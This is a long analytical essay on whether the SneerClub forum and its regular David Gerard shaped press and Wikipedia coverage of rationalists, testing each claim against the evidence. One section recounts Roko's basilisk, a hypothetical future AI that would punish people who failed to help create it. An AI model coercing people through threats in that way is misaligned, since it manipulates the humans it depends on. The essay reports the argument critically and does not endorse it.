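# SneerClub's influence on journalists and on Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru

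## What SneerClub is and what would count as influence

SneerClub is an online community whose members make fun of rationalists, effective altruists and people who expect artificial intelligence to wipe out humanity. It began in 2015 or 2016 as the Reddit forum r/SneerClub, and since 2023 it has also run on awful.systems, an independent forum site. It is tiny by internet standards, and the awful.systems branch listed a little over 1,200 readers in spring 2026. Some of its targets still accuse at least one of its regulars of influencing how newspapers and Wikipedia cover them. Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, have attacked the same groups in academic writing, and the forum may or may not have influenced them.

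### The targets

"Rationalist" here refers to the community that grew around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better, and Slate Star Codex, the blog of a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. Its favourite subjects include cognitive biases, probability, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and AI. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman machines, but came to fear that a carelessly designed one could destroy humanity.

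Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of its money buys malaria nets, and some pays for work on risks from AI. Much of the reasoning behind the AI work comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists also belong to the LessWrong community, though many others have no interest in it.

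Neoreaction is an online movement whose followers want hierarchy and a single ruler in place of liberal democracy. It grew from a blog that the programmer Curtis Yarvin began in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. People disagree about how close it is to the rationalists. In *Reliable Sources*, a long investigation from 2024, the writer TracingWoodgrains treats the two as separate groups that mostly dislike each other. Yudkowsky thought people should block neoreactionaries, and Alexander wrote a detailed rebuttal of their claims. TracingWoodgrains admits to strong opinions on the subject and counts many rationalists and effective altruists as friends. One reader who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the essay understated the link, and pointed to the recent Manifest conference and the party that Yarvin held after it.

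### From r/badphilosophy to awful.systems

r/badphilosophy is a subreddit, or Reddit forum, for laughing at bad philosophy. Posts about Yudkowsky and LessWrong kept appearing there and in similar forums for other academic subjects. Members later explained to newcomers that there were too many of these posts and they didn't all fit, so somebody created SneerClub for them. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club*, written from the targets' side, gives the same origin. According to the entry, r/badphilosophy's sidebar advertised the new forum as "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015", but the entry also gives 2016 as the starting year.

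SneerClub's house rule is "This is sneer club, not debate club", with an exception for amusing debate. In a typical thread, members pick apart a passage from a rationalist blog for laughs. Some threads involve research, such as one in which a member went through tax filings, court papers and a Guardian report to work out who owns Lighthaven, the rationalists' event campus in Berkeley. In others, members share magazine articles they enjoyed. Members regularly draw on the press, so agreement between the forum and the press doesn't by itself show that the forum influenced journalists.

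In 2023 the community set up on awful.systems, next to a sister forum called TechTakes that criticizes the technology industry more broadly. Reddit began charging heavily for access to its data the same year. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* reports that the developer of one popular app calculated the new prices would cost $20 million a year, and that Reddit users began planning a protest. The timing alone does not show that the community's move was connected to the protest.

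The reason for the later return to Reddit is clearer. Google rolled out AI-written summaries in its search results in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that users quickly noticed how wrong some of them were. Some of the errors came from jokes on Reddit. A member explained that headlines about the summaries had inspired the return, because if Reddit was going to sell its data to Google, members might as well supply some sludge. Both branches have been active since then.

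awful.systems also keeps a public archive of old r/SneerClub threads, so anyone can look up what members were writing before a given article or paper came out. Private messages are another matter, and so are the people who read a thread and never posted.

### Who posts there, and why

Newcomers often ask what SneerClub is for, and the answers give a decent picture of how members see it. One member said the only ideology they shared was "not a Nazi". The forum leans left. A Marxist who posted there occasionally thought Marxists were over-represented but hardly a majority, and suggested that this was because rationalists are more hostile to Marxism than to other creeds, and people who have had a bad time with rationalists look for company. Another member attributed it to Marxists simply writing the most.

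Members came to SneerClub by different routes. A former psychology student had liked LessWrong's material on biases until it began to look like familiar research under new names. A graduate student from a working-class European background found the Silicon Valley libertarianism alienating. Some members still thought the rationalists had good goals and wanted to understand what had gone wrong. When someone planning a career in AI or animal welfare asked about effective altruism, members were fairly kind about charities that measure the good they do per dollar. They scorned the money spent on existential risks, arguing that nobody can derive the probabilities.

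Members also noticed more and more former Slate Star Codex readers among them. In February 2019 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson swore off reading SneerClub in a blog post, *De-sneering my life*, and two commenters explained why they had turned to the forum. One had spent over two years in the "Culture War" thread, a huge running discussion of race, gender and immigration on the Slate Star Codex subreddit. This commenter had argued calmly and at length with white nationalists there, had lost because they were more numerous and never got tired, and found SneerClub a relief afterward. The other admired Aaronson's work but had joined SneerClub because its criticism of those threads seemed right.

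Aaronson disagreed about the threads. He had found appalling comments in them, but as often as not somebody was answering those comments patiently, and he doubted that many places on the internet still worked that way. Either way, these two critics had formed their views inside a rationalist space before they posted on SneerClub. People like that can talk to a reporter or write an essay without having learned anything from the forum.

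Aaronson, one of the forum's targets, saw it as much uglier. He had been spending hours every week reading it and lying awake over why "two thousand Redditors" hated him. He thought its members had adopted nastiness and bad faith as principles, and that they searched the Culture War thread for inflammatory comments to smear Alexander with, most of which Alexander had never seen. There is no reason to doubt his account of being a target, and it is compatible with the reasons the disillusioned readers gave for coming.

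In a passage reproduced on LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky used "Sneer Club" to mean any group that enjoys getting together to pick on designated targets. He suspected that such groups attract people with callous and manipulative personalities ("Bullies, in a word"), but flagged most of this as guesswork. His examples were RationalWiki, a sceptical and satirical wiki that has long criticised LessWrong, and a forum for Harry Potter fan fiction. He didn't mention the subreddit, but its members were evidently delighted with the passage and put it in their sidebar.

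### David Gerard

David Gerard matters far more here than the other regulars. He is an Australian systems administrator who has written two sceptical books about cryptocurrency. By TracingWoodgrains's count, he has made more than 200,000 edits to Wikipedia, where he has been an administrator since 2004. He has also at times been the site's volunteer press contact in Britain. He has edited RationalWiki about 30,000 times and looks after its servers. He commented on r/SneerClub and posts often on the awful.systems branch.

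Not everything Gerard does should be attributed to SneerClub, because he was writing about LessWrong and effective altruism before the subreddit existed. He built RationalWiki's article on LessWrong soon after the site opened. He joined LessWrong itself in October 2010 and left more than three thousand comments there over the next few years, mostly civil ones. In April 2014 he created a scathing RationalWiki article on effective altruism. He would have had his opinions, and many links to support them, without the subreddit.

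Gerard also has other roles, so a journalist who contacts him may be asking about bitcoin or Wikipedia. The forum has no officers who could appoint him to act for it. It seems fair to credit SneerClub with something he did only if the forum contributed, for instance if members had dug up the material in a thread or several of them took part. He has been quite open about his contacts with reporters, but they are primarily evidence about him rather than the forum.

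### Contact, use, priority and dependence

"Influence" is a loose word. It is easier to get somewhere with four narrower questions, which can have different answers for the same article.

Contact means that something passed from the forum, or from one of its members, to the writer. An email would settle the question. A member's claim to have sent something is weaker evidence. Reporters often accept background material, which they may use without quoting or naming the person who gave it, so the absence of a name in the finished article proves very little. Reporters can also read the public threads without telling anyone.

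Another test is use, meaning whether the material appears in the published work. A reporter may receive forty links and print nothing from any of them. The best evidence of use is a peculiar detail found in both places, such as an obscure quotation or, better still, a mistake. Mapmakers used to add fake streets to catch anyone who copied their maps, and a copied error works the same way.

Priority means who said something first. Dates can rule out borrowing, since no paper can borrow from a thread written later, but they can't establish it by themselves. In at least one case, the influence seems to have run towards the forum. The awful.systems sidebar now includes a promise to hurl "ordure at the TREACLES", an anagram of TESCREAL, the acronym that Gebru and Torres coined for a cluster of movements including rationalism and EA. Other people had also made many of the forum's arguments earlier.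 One member described rationalism as a descendant of Christian ideas about history moving towards redemption. Another asked whether the thought was original and was told that it wasn't, with a reference to the philosopher John Gray and links to two critiques of Silicon Valley culture from decades earlier, so a later critic who makes the same comparison could have got it from Gray.

Dependence, meaning that the work would have been different without the forum, is the hardest to establish. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence is usually what the writer says. A writer can also depend on the forum while rejecting its framing. In one small, clear case, Aaronson wrote that SneerClub had motivated him to spend some hours wading through the Culture War threads, which he had found unreadable. The forum changed what he read, but he still defended the threads afterward.

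A resemblance between a SneerClub thread and a later article proves little about influence. Suppose a blogger called Marsh publishes a post in March arguing that charities waste their money on the old. In April a SneerClub thread quotes the worst sentence and jeers at it. In June a newspaper profile of Marsh quotes the same sentence with the same distaste. The journalist could have picked out that sentence and disliked it without seeing the thread, because the post is public and anyone writing a profile of Marsh would read it.

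As a rough illustration, suppose every reporter who had seen the thread would quote the sentence, and so would nine in ten of those who hadn't. If we started at even odds that this reporter had read the thread, the quotation would raise the probability only to about 53 percent. Now suppose the thread misquoted Marsh, writing "always" where the post had "often", and the newspaper printed the same error. If half the reporters who had seen the thread would copy the error, and one in a hundred of the others would make it on their own, the probability would rise from 50 to about 98 percent. That would be strong evidence of contact and use, but dependence would remain uncertain, because without the thread the reporter might have found Marsh's post and quoted the sentence correctly.

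## What members say they gave to reporters

David Gerard, a SneerClub regular, said online that he had supplied material for two critical articles about the rationalists, which ran in major newspapers in February 2021 and June 2024. His statements are good evidence that he gave the press something. They are weaker evidence of how much it mattered, because he was describing his own role to readers who would enjoy hearing about it.

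### Slate Star Codex in the New York Times

One commenter from the rationalist community remembered Cade Metz, a technology reporter for the New York Times, contacting people who work on risks from AI in January 2020. By June he was preparing an article about Scott Alexander and Slate Star Codex. Aaronson recalled in *Archive for February, 2021* (2021) that Metz told him in June 2020 that the rationalists had been right about covid early on, and that this was partly why he wanted to write the piece.

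Then Alexander found out that the article would include his surname. *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his announcement. "Scott Alexander" was his real first and middle name, and he admitted that he hadn't always hidden his surname well, but he thought it was still better hidden than it would be if the Times printed it. He wanted his patients to know little about him, and he had received death threats. He deleted the blog in protest. About 8,000 people signed a petition asking the Times to leave the name out. Alexander eventually quit his clinic, set up his own practice, and in early 2021 went back to blogging under his full name. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out a few weeks later, on February 13.

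Gerard was thrilled with the Times article. In posts that TracingWoodgrains quotes, he wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and could see "the ghosts of what i sent" in the result. He thought the Times had several sources behind every phrase but had put the article through a "mealymouthed centrist filter". He also said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's real name. He wrote that the article wasn't the one "we" had wanted, and he suspected Metz had wanted a stronger one too, but that it was good enough.

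Two days after the article appeared, Aaronson asked how an angry SneerClubber had ended up, "according to his own boast", basically dictating its content. But Gerard had claimed less influence than that. He complained that the article was too mild, which he would have had little reason to do if he had dictated it, and his word "ghosts" suggests traces of his input, not passages he could point to.

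Still, there is little reason to doubt that the contact happened. Gerard posted about it under his own name, and he had material to share and a motive to share it. Years earlier, Metz had written critically about Wikipedia and its administrators, including Gerard, so he presumably knew that Gerard had strong feelings and remembered old disputes.

In a 2024 interview with Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, Metz said that his story rested on wide reporting and that he had found Alexander's name in under five minutes. Aaronson's experience fits the first claim. He spent many hours answering Metz's calls and emails, explained the background to Metz's other interviews, and suggested rationalists for him to talk to. Some agreed, others refused, and a few were livid that Aaronson had shared their email addresses. Whatever Gerard sent, Metz already had a lot of material from other people.

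#### Looking for the ghosts

A copied mistake would be the best sign that Gerard's material got into print, but there is no obvious one to look for. Aaronson listed fourteen objections to the article, but he wrote that the trouble was insinuation, through loaded words and missing context, rather than false statements.

His list is still useful because it includes some fairly obscure details. Metz reported that Alexander had once included Nick Land, a neoreactionary thinker, in his blogroll (a blog's sidebar list of recommended sites) and had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his views on race and IQ. Aaronson objected that Land was mainly known for strange writing on AI and philosophy when Alexander linked to him, and that the Murray positions Alexander had endorsed, such as a universal basic income, had nothing to do with race.

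The old blogroll is where one would look for traces of Gerard's material, because somebody who had collected material on Alexander for years would remember it, and a reporter new to the subject might not think to check it. But Alexander had published both the blogroll and the Murray post himself, and plenty of his other critics could have pointed Metz to them. We would need to see what Gerard sent to know whether Metz used his copy.

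The article's slant is even harder to trace. Aaronson read the article as arguing that rationalism is a gateway drug to dangerous beliefs, with a focus on the alt-right. Gerard had been pressing that connection for years. In many conversations with Metz, Aaronson had argued that rationalism could also lead people away from extremism, and that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Trump. None of this appeared in the article. Aaronson later complained that it left out fourteen things, all of which he had told Metz.

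Even if Metz had never heard from Gerard, he or an editor might have found Aaronson unpersuasive. Aaronson himself did not know which choices were Metz's and which were his editors'. Those choices therefore don't establish that Metz listened to Gerard instead.

Much had also happened since June that could have made the article more negative without any help from SneerClub. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* (2021) describes the original plan as a largely positive piece about Alexander's early warnings on covid. It then recounts the hostility that followed, as Alexander's loyal readers bombarded Metz. The deletion of the blog had also become a news story. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's new blog, suggested that many readers vaguely suspect the leaders of big tech companies of plotting against them, and that the Times was selling those readers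 a look at where the plotting happens. Any of these could explain the change of tone, as could some combination of them and Gerard's material.

#### The name

Gerard's influence looks weakest on the surname, the detail Alexander's supporters cared about most, because Metz did not need him to supply it. Alexander's announcement shows that Metz had found it by June 2020, and Reason, which thought the Times had treated Alexander unfairly, conceded that anyone could find the name through Google.

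According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard saw his opportunity when Alexander made the announcement. If that order is right, Gerard was encouraging the paper to do something it had already told Alexander it would do. He might have made Metz more determined if he had written to him earlier, but the posts that TracingWoodgrains quotes don't establish the date. By the time the article came out, Alexander had been blogging under the name for weeks. The Times did force him to rearrange his life, but it did so by saying in June that it intended to publish the name, and there is no sign that this intention came from Gerard.

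#### The article's defenders

People who thought the article was fair had less reason to wonder who was behind it. *The Framers and the Framed*, on The Scholar's Stage, lists nine writers who sided against the Times, including Alexander and Aaronson, and three who defended it. It calls Elizabeth Spiers's defence the most compelling. The other two were by Will Wilkinson and Elizabeth Sandifer, an old friend of Gerard's who had written a book about neoreaction. One writer who had been around the rationalists since the beginning learned little from Metz's piece but found nothing especially objectionable in it, and noticed that nearly everybody else disagreed.

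Matthew Yglesias took a middle position in his Slow Boring post *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*. He called the article terrible but thought Alexander's view of it was too conspiratorial. That seems about right for the question of influence too, because an article's flaws can please a hostile source who didn't cause them.

On the four tests, contact between Gerard and Metz is very likely and use of Gerard's material is plausible, which the blogroll might help confirm. Gerard has priority because he criticized Alexander several years before Metz did, but that doesn't make him the source of any particular sentence. There is almost no evidence of dependence. There is also little sign of SneerClub's own involvement. Gerard's "we" suggests that he and his readers had been hoping for the same article, but he said that he sent the material himself.

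### Lighthaven in the Guardian

The second case involves an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, which the Guardian published on June 16, 2024, under a headline about Sam Bankman-Fried's funding of "a group with racist ties". This was Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley. In the opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted on its website, the reporters joined two stories. In one, the administrators of FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, wanted almost $5 million back and alleged in new court filings that the money had gone towards buying the $20 million campus.

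The other story was about guests at Lighthaven, which had just hosted Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Wilson and Winston went through the advertised speakers and found several with links to what they called scientific racism. One had published a paper called *Defending Eugenics*. Another had lost a contract with the New York Times a day after the newspaper announced it, when Gawker reported on the outlets he had written for. A third had resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University after protests.

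A SneerClub member shared the article the same day and said it involved all of the forum's favourite people. Gerard replied that the reporters hadn't quoted him, but that he "did supply a pile of background" for the article. He added that Wilson and Winston spend a lot of their time chasing neo-Nazis. Another member thanked him and said he was doing god's work.

This claim is more modest than the one about Metz, and therefore easier to believe. Gerard described ordinary background work and didn't claim to recognize anything in the text. TracingWoodgrains, a target who had attended Manifest, named Gerard's comment as the most direct inspiration for writing *Reliable Sources*.

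#### Errors and corrections

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, complained that the article contained factual errors, and the Guardian amended it on June 17. Gerard started a SneerClub thread to laugh at the complaint, and a member pasted in the correction. The original article had named Lightcone as the sole member, or owner, of the company Lightcone Rose Garden, when the owner was the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit. It had also wrongly described Habryka as that company's registered agent, who receives its legal papers, and Manifund as a prediction market. The newspaper added a comment from Habryka that had arrived after publication. He had shown the newspaper an escrow document recording a $1 million deposit from a company in the FTX group, later refunded, and said this meant the money had never entered Lightcone's bank account.

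The Manifund mistake is the most useful one for the copied-error test. Manifold is the prediction market, while Manifund gives money to charitable projects. A SneerClub member pointed out the confusion in the thread where people first shared the Guardian article, so Wilson and Winston would have had a decent chance of getting this right if they had been working from the forum's collective knowledge. The other two errors concern who owns and represents a company, and look more like misreadings of corporate records than forum gossip. This makes it unlikely that the reporters were simply writing up what SneerClub told them, though Gerard may still have given them background that covered other things or contained the same errors.

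#### What was left of the complaint

Many rationalists and effective altruists thought the errors discredited the article. One blogger called it the newest entry in a series of smears, and objected that when it mentioned Alexander, it linked to Metz's article from 2021. (The link is a reminder that influence can be indirect. If something of Gerard's did get into the Times, the Guardian could pass its readers on to it without his doing anything further.)

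Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued over the money. One asked where the article departed from FTX's legal complaint, since the two seemed consistent. Another replied that the headline presented an allegation as fact, and that the reporters had not warned readers how unreliable a complaint in a bankruptcy case can be. Even after the correction, Habryka's side didn't appear in the article until the tenth paragraph.

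The reporting on the speakers held up better. Another commenter on the same forum agreed that the journalists had got many basic facts wrong, but was doubly frustrated because people were discussing almost nothing else. Nobody had challenged the allegation that the conference included speakers with ties to racists and eugenicists. Someone on LessWrong made much the same point about Habryka's response, and readers voted the comment down to minus six, which Gerard noted with some pleasure.

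Habryka answered that Manifest was someone else's conference. Lightcone ran its own event, LessOnline, and he said he would have removed a writer from its list of recommended blogs for actual racism. Manifest's organizers had a looser policy of inviting people who were popular and shared their interests, which he thought had some advantages. SneerClub's members found this ridiculous, and one pointed out that LessOnline had been advertising Manifest and selling discounted tickets to both.

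Members also thought that the complaint about errors had backfired. One wrote that the rationalists had concentrated on small details, which let the Guardian correct those and leave the main accusation in place. This member was partisan, but the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had no wish to help SneerClub, had reached nearly the same conclusion.

The reporters needed the least help with the strongest part of the article. The conference had put its guest list on its website, and they could have found the Gawker report, the eugenics paper and the university protests by searching for the speakers' names. Wilson and Winston also already specialized in the far right. The financial half came from court filings. Gerard's background may have saved them time, or explained how Lightcone, LessWrong and Manifest fit together, which is confusing. They could plausibly have written the article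 without him, perhaps in a slightly different form. Contact is therefore likely in this case as well, but there is less evidence that the reporters used what he gave them than in the Times case, where an old blogroll is at least debatable evidence.

### From the press to the forum

The thread about the Guardian article shows that members also learned things from reporters. One regular at the forum, which is devoted to mocking these circles, had apparently not heard of one of the article's main examples, the man who wrote *Defending Eugenics*, until the Guardian wrote about him. This member posted a video of his talk at the previous year's Manifest and grumbled about having hoped to get through the day "without learning about a new weirdo", then watched the talk and wrote up the worst parts for the others. Other members joined in with jokes and arguments about inbreeding in dogs and bananas.

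The same thing happened with the ownership of Lighthaven, one of the subjects the Guardian had made a mistake about. The SneerClub member who looked into it in 2026 relied partly on the Guardian's reporting, so a journalist who used that thread now would be getting some information that originally came from journalism. A lot of the forum's posts are simpler than this. In one thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, a member copied out passages from a satirical guide to becoming a venture capitalist with opinions, and added only the word "Masterful".

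SneerClub was not very visible to its targets at this stage either. On one of the rationalists' forums, TracingWoodgrains complained about Gerard's part in the Guardian article. Gerard believed this was the first time anyone on those forums had linked to the new SneerClub, and members were delighted.

Metz later wrote about Lighthaven, and one could easily see SneerClub's influence in his reporting where there may have been none. LessWrong readers discussing *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting* were annoyed that the people he chose to ask about the place were an archaeologist and a nun who taught theology. One thought he was trying to portray rationalism as a cult by a standard that would fit any group with shared ideas. Another joked that if Silicon Valley really were a religious movement, Metz would describe it as cold-eyed pragmatism.

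In June 2024 a SneerClub member quoted Lighthaven's website, with its cozy firepits and its hopes for billions of flourishing galaxies, and inserted "Definitely not a cult" between the paragraphs. The joke came before Metz's article, but his choice of sources suggests a more direct explanation for the comparison than SneerClub's influence, since a theologian can be expected to talk about religion. The comparison was also far older than the thread. Gerard had complained of a "personality cult" around Yudkowsky in RationalWiki's article on LessWrong years before SneerClub existed.

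## The trail through Wikipedia, RationalWiki and a book

Gerard's messages to reporters are private, but Wikipedia publicly records every edit with its date and the editor's name. In *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains concluded from years of Gerard's edits that he had steered Wikipedia's article on LessWrong towards two embarrassing subjects, neoreaction and a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk.

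Wikipedia forbids editors to put their own research into articles. They have to cite published work, preferably from outlets that other editors accept as reliable, and a wiki that anyone can edit doesn't qualify. But a claim from such a wiki can still reach Wikipedia indirectly. Suppose a critic writes on a small wiki that a chess club is full of monarchists. A friend repeats the claim in a book, a reviewer summarizes the book on an academic website, and the critic then cites the review on Wikipedia. A reader who checks the footnote will assume that a scholar investigated the claim, though only the critic did. The claim may still be true, and nobody has necessarily lied.

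### From TechCrunch to a footnote

TracingWoodgrains thinks something close to this happened with neoreaction. In November 2013 the technology site TechCrunch published an introduction to the movement, "Geeks for Monarchy", which mentioned in passing that neoreactionaries occasionally "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". TracingWoodgrains does not object to the remark and considers the article excellent.

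Gerard began working on RationalWiki's article about neoreaction in early 2014, and one of his first changes was to bring LessWrong into it. His main example was Michael Anissimov, who worked for years at Yudkowsky's AI institute and later became a neoreactionary. Anissimov told TracingWoodgrains that he started reading Yarvin around 2008 but kept quiet about it at work, and discussed his politics openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. He then founded a blog called More Right. Rationalists linked to it at first but backed away once they saw how extreme it was. By March 2021 the RationalWiki article, *Neoreactionary movement*, credited TechCrunch with bringing neoreaction to attention outside the Bay Area and LessWrong, implying that LessWrong's readers already knew about it.

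Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a self-published collection of six essays, came next. The main essay discusses Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin and Nick Land. When Sandifer was raising money for the book in May 2016, Gerard advertised the campaign and said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". Sandifer thanks him in the acknowledgments for pointing her to sources, and she cites RationalWiki's article on Roko's Basilisk. This is unusually strong evidence of influence because both Gerard and Sandifer publicly acknowledged his help.

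On September 23, 2016, the academic website Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published Adam Riggio's review of the book. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard added the review to Wikipedia's LessWrong article and described his edit as adding more reliable sources for the neoreaction claim. The footnote fits this chronology. Its access date, which usually shows when an editor consulted the page, is October 5, 2016, twelve days after the review came out.

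It is less certain whether anyone planned this. TracingWoodgrains writes in one place that "they got another friend to review the book", but elsewhere calls Riggio a friend of a friend. We can't determine from an edit history whether somebody asked Riggio for a review or he decided to write one himself.

### Other sources for the same claim

The claim would probably have reached Wikipedia without the book. The 2026 version of the article cites a piece about Peter Thiel that Elmo Keep wrote for the news site Fusion in June 2016, three months before Riggio's review. Keep thought that LessWrong's discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology had attracted some neoreactionary readers. The article still cites Riggio's review, but now for a sentence about how strongly Yudkowsky has rejected neoreaction. Riggio had written that Yudkowsky found his reactionary fans' racist politics "disgusting".

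Keep may have read RationalWiki. In 2019 a Wikipedia editor called PDVk deleted the neoreaction section, arguing that every source for it had taken the idea from RationalWiki or from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article. Gerard asked for backup on a noticeboard about fringe theories, and the section stayed. PDVk's argument was too sweeping, because TechCrunch made its remark before Gerard started adding LessWrong to RationalWiki's neoreaction article, and when Wikipedia had no separate article on LessWrong to copy from.

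PDVk may have been right about some of the later sources. Gerard had cited a Breitbart article claiming that neoreaction grew out of comments on LessWrong. That can't be right, because Yarvin started his blog in 2007 and LessWrong opened in 2009. Gerard had also cited an article in the German newspaper FAZ that made the same connection. TracingWoodgrains asked the newspaper where it came from, and the editors replied that the notes no longer existed. TracingWoodgrains's best guess is that FAZ relied on one of Gerard's articles, which is reasonable, but a German journalist could also have read TechCrunch or Breitbart.

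LessWrong's users may have reinforced the site's association with neoreaction themselves. One commenter there described a loop in which discussions of neoreaction led outsiders to connect it with LessWrong, and the outsiders then came to ask about it, which started more discussions. The commenter wanted people to discuss it on Slate Star Codex instead.

### The survey

Gerard himself added the best-known evidence against a strong connection between LessWrong and neoreaction. After someone pointed out that neoreaction wasn't popular on the site, he cited a survey in which fewer than 2 percent of members called themselves neoreactionaries. Over the next few years he questioned the survey's reliability several times, and he eventually deleted it when he gave neoreaction its own section. The current Wikipedia article cites a 2016 survey in which 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.9 percent, chose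 the label. LessWrong users have also mentioned 2 and 3 percent for other years, and one thought most neoreactionaries had since moved to their own sites.

These numbers are good evidence that LessWrong was not a neoreactionary website. They are much weaker evidence about how important LessWrong was to neoreactionaries, because the movement was tiny. If it had only 500 committed followers in 2016, the 28 respondents would be under 1 percent of survey takers but more than 5 percent of the movement, a large share for one website that was mostly about other things. The survey also missed anyone who shared some neoreactionary ideas but disliked the name.

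The evidence supports TechCrunch's modest remark but not Breitbart's origin story. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who brought up Manifest and Yarvin's party had a fair point about the recent scene, but conceded that the two groups might once have been as separate as TracingWoodgrains described. The objection therefore does little to justify what Gerard wrote in 2016.

### Roko's Basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that is otherwise benevolent but wants people to build it sooner. It might commit itself to punishing everyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped. The AI couldn't change the past, but people who foresaw the punishment might start helping, and Roko thought this could make the threat worthwhile under a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had developed. People who had never heard of the AI would be safe, so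 reading the argument would put you in danger. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

Other commenters quickly rejected the argument, as did Yudkowsky, who thought that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment once it existed. But Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky also worried that a better version of the argument might work. He deleted the post and banned the topic, which made it famous. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake", and RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* included the remark.

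Gerard edited that article hundreds of times from early 2013 onward. A user in *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about a webcomic, noticed that RationalWiki's page was solidly at the top of Google's results and suggested that LessWrong explain what its members actually thought.

On July 17, 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article on the basilisk, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach may well have read RationalWiki, since anyone researching the subject could have come across it. But TracingWoodgrains doesn't report any contact between him and Gerard, and the affair had been notorious for years.

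TracingWoodgrains found that another administrator, Sandstein, added a section on the basilisk to Wikipedia the day after the Slate article appeared, and that Gerard started editing it a day later. The date on the Slate footnote, July 18, agrees with this. Wikipedia would therefore have covered the basilisk without Gerard.

Gerard kept the basilisk prominent. In 2015 he moved it back into a separate section after other editors had merged it into the site's history, and he tried to reduce the list of related articles to a single link, to RationalWiki. In 2018 he deleted the news that LessWrong had new managers and a redesign, because no reliable source had reported it. Each edit had some justification in Wikipedia's rules, but together they made a scandal that was four years old when Slate noticed it look like the main thing about the site.

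Gerard's position in one of these quarrels looks stronger now than it does in TracingWoodgrains's account. He wanted to keep a statement implying that the taboo on the basilisk had lasted five years. His opponents objected that people had been discussing it normally well before that period ended. Gerard lost, waited six months and put the statement back. Wikipedia's articles on LessWrong and on the basilisk both give the five-year figure today, citing LessWrong's own wiki. Both sides could have been right, since the rule may have stayed in place long after people stopped obeying it.

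There is a little evidence that the emphasis affected readers. One LessWrong user looked the site up on Wikipedia before reading further, and came away thinking it was mostly right but "fixates a weird amount on the basilisk thing". The user also had a friend who thought everyone on LessWrong was an idiot because of the basilisk, and who seemed to have got the idea from Wikipedia.

### The ban

Gerard started editing Wikipedia's page about Scott Alexander in June 2020, the day after Alexander announced that the New York Times would print his surname. He soon became the page's most active editor. He removed most of the material unrelated to the dispute with the Times, and he kept restoring a reference to an obscure academic paper that Alexander had written under his full name. TracingWoodgrains takes this as an attempt to get around Wikipedia's preference for omitting names that people want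 to conceal. The edits can't prove a motive, but Gerard also said he had encouraged the Times to print the name, so the inference seems fairly safe.

After the Times published its article in February 2021, other editors cited a rule that people shouldn't edit the biography of someone with whom they have a serious dispute. Gerard told them to stop casting aspersions and demanded proof from his Wikipedia edits. Some editors defended him. One thought the rule covered only disputes in which both sides took part, and another pointed out that sanctions were supposed to prevent harm, not punish people.

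It looked as if nothing would happen until Wugapodes, an administrator who had stayed out of the dispute, wrote an angry summary. It seemed to Wugapodes that Gerard had called Alexander a neo-Nazi, contributed significantly to an article that others described as a hit piece, and used Wikipedia to promote his own view despite an obvious conflict of interest. The community voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander. TracingWoodgrains implies that the ban also covered the LessWrong article, where Gerard had been the most frequent editor.

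The vote is important evidence because it came three years before *Reliable Sources* and from other Wikipedia editors, many of whom presumably had no stake in rationalism. But they were voting on whether Gerard had a conflict of interest, not on whether LessWrong had ties to neoreaction. They also didn't need to find out how much of his material the Times had used, since helping a newspaper with a critical article about someone is a conflict of interest even if the newspaper doesn't use the material.

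### Objections to the investigation, and Gerard's answers

TracingWoodgrains doubted that anyone who could write this story would be neutral about it, and didn't claim to be an exception. Several LessWrong readers were glad to have the essay and didn't dispute its account of Gerard's edits, but disliked how it explained his motives. In the essay, Gerard falls in love with the early internet, feels betrayed as it changes, and makes LessWrong the scapegoat. One reader wondered whether something in his private life might explain more, and whether the research would have turned it up. Another, who had dealt with Gerard on Tumblr, was just as mystified by him after reading the essay as before. TracingWoodgrains replied that the essay gave sources for its facts and marked its opinions as opinions.

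Gerard once deleted the Wikipedia page about Torres, one of the rationalists' fiercest critics, so a grudge against rationalists also can't explain everything he did on the site.

Gerard declined to comment for the essay, writing that he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time", but his earlier answers give some idea of his position. When an editor questioned the neoreaction section in 2019, he asked what the reliable sources said. He also rejected the suggestion that he was as partisan as the rationalists who edited Wikipedia, because he thought they were promoting a fringe movement and he wasn't promoting anything. According to TracingWoodgrains, he told LessWrong users in 2017 that if the sources referred back to him, that only meant he was an expert on the subject. He may be an expert, but that doesn't answer the complaint about circular sourcing, because a second source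 adds no independent support if it got its information from the same expert as the first.

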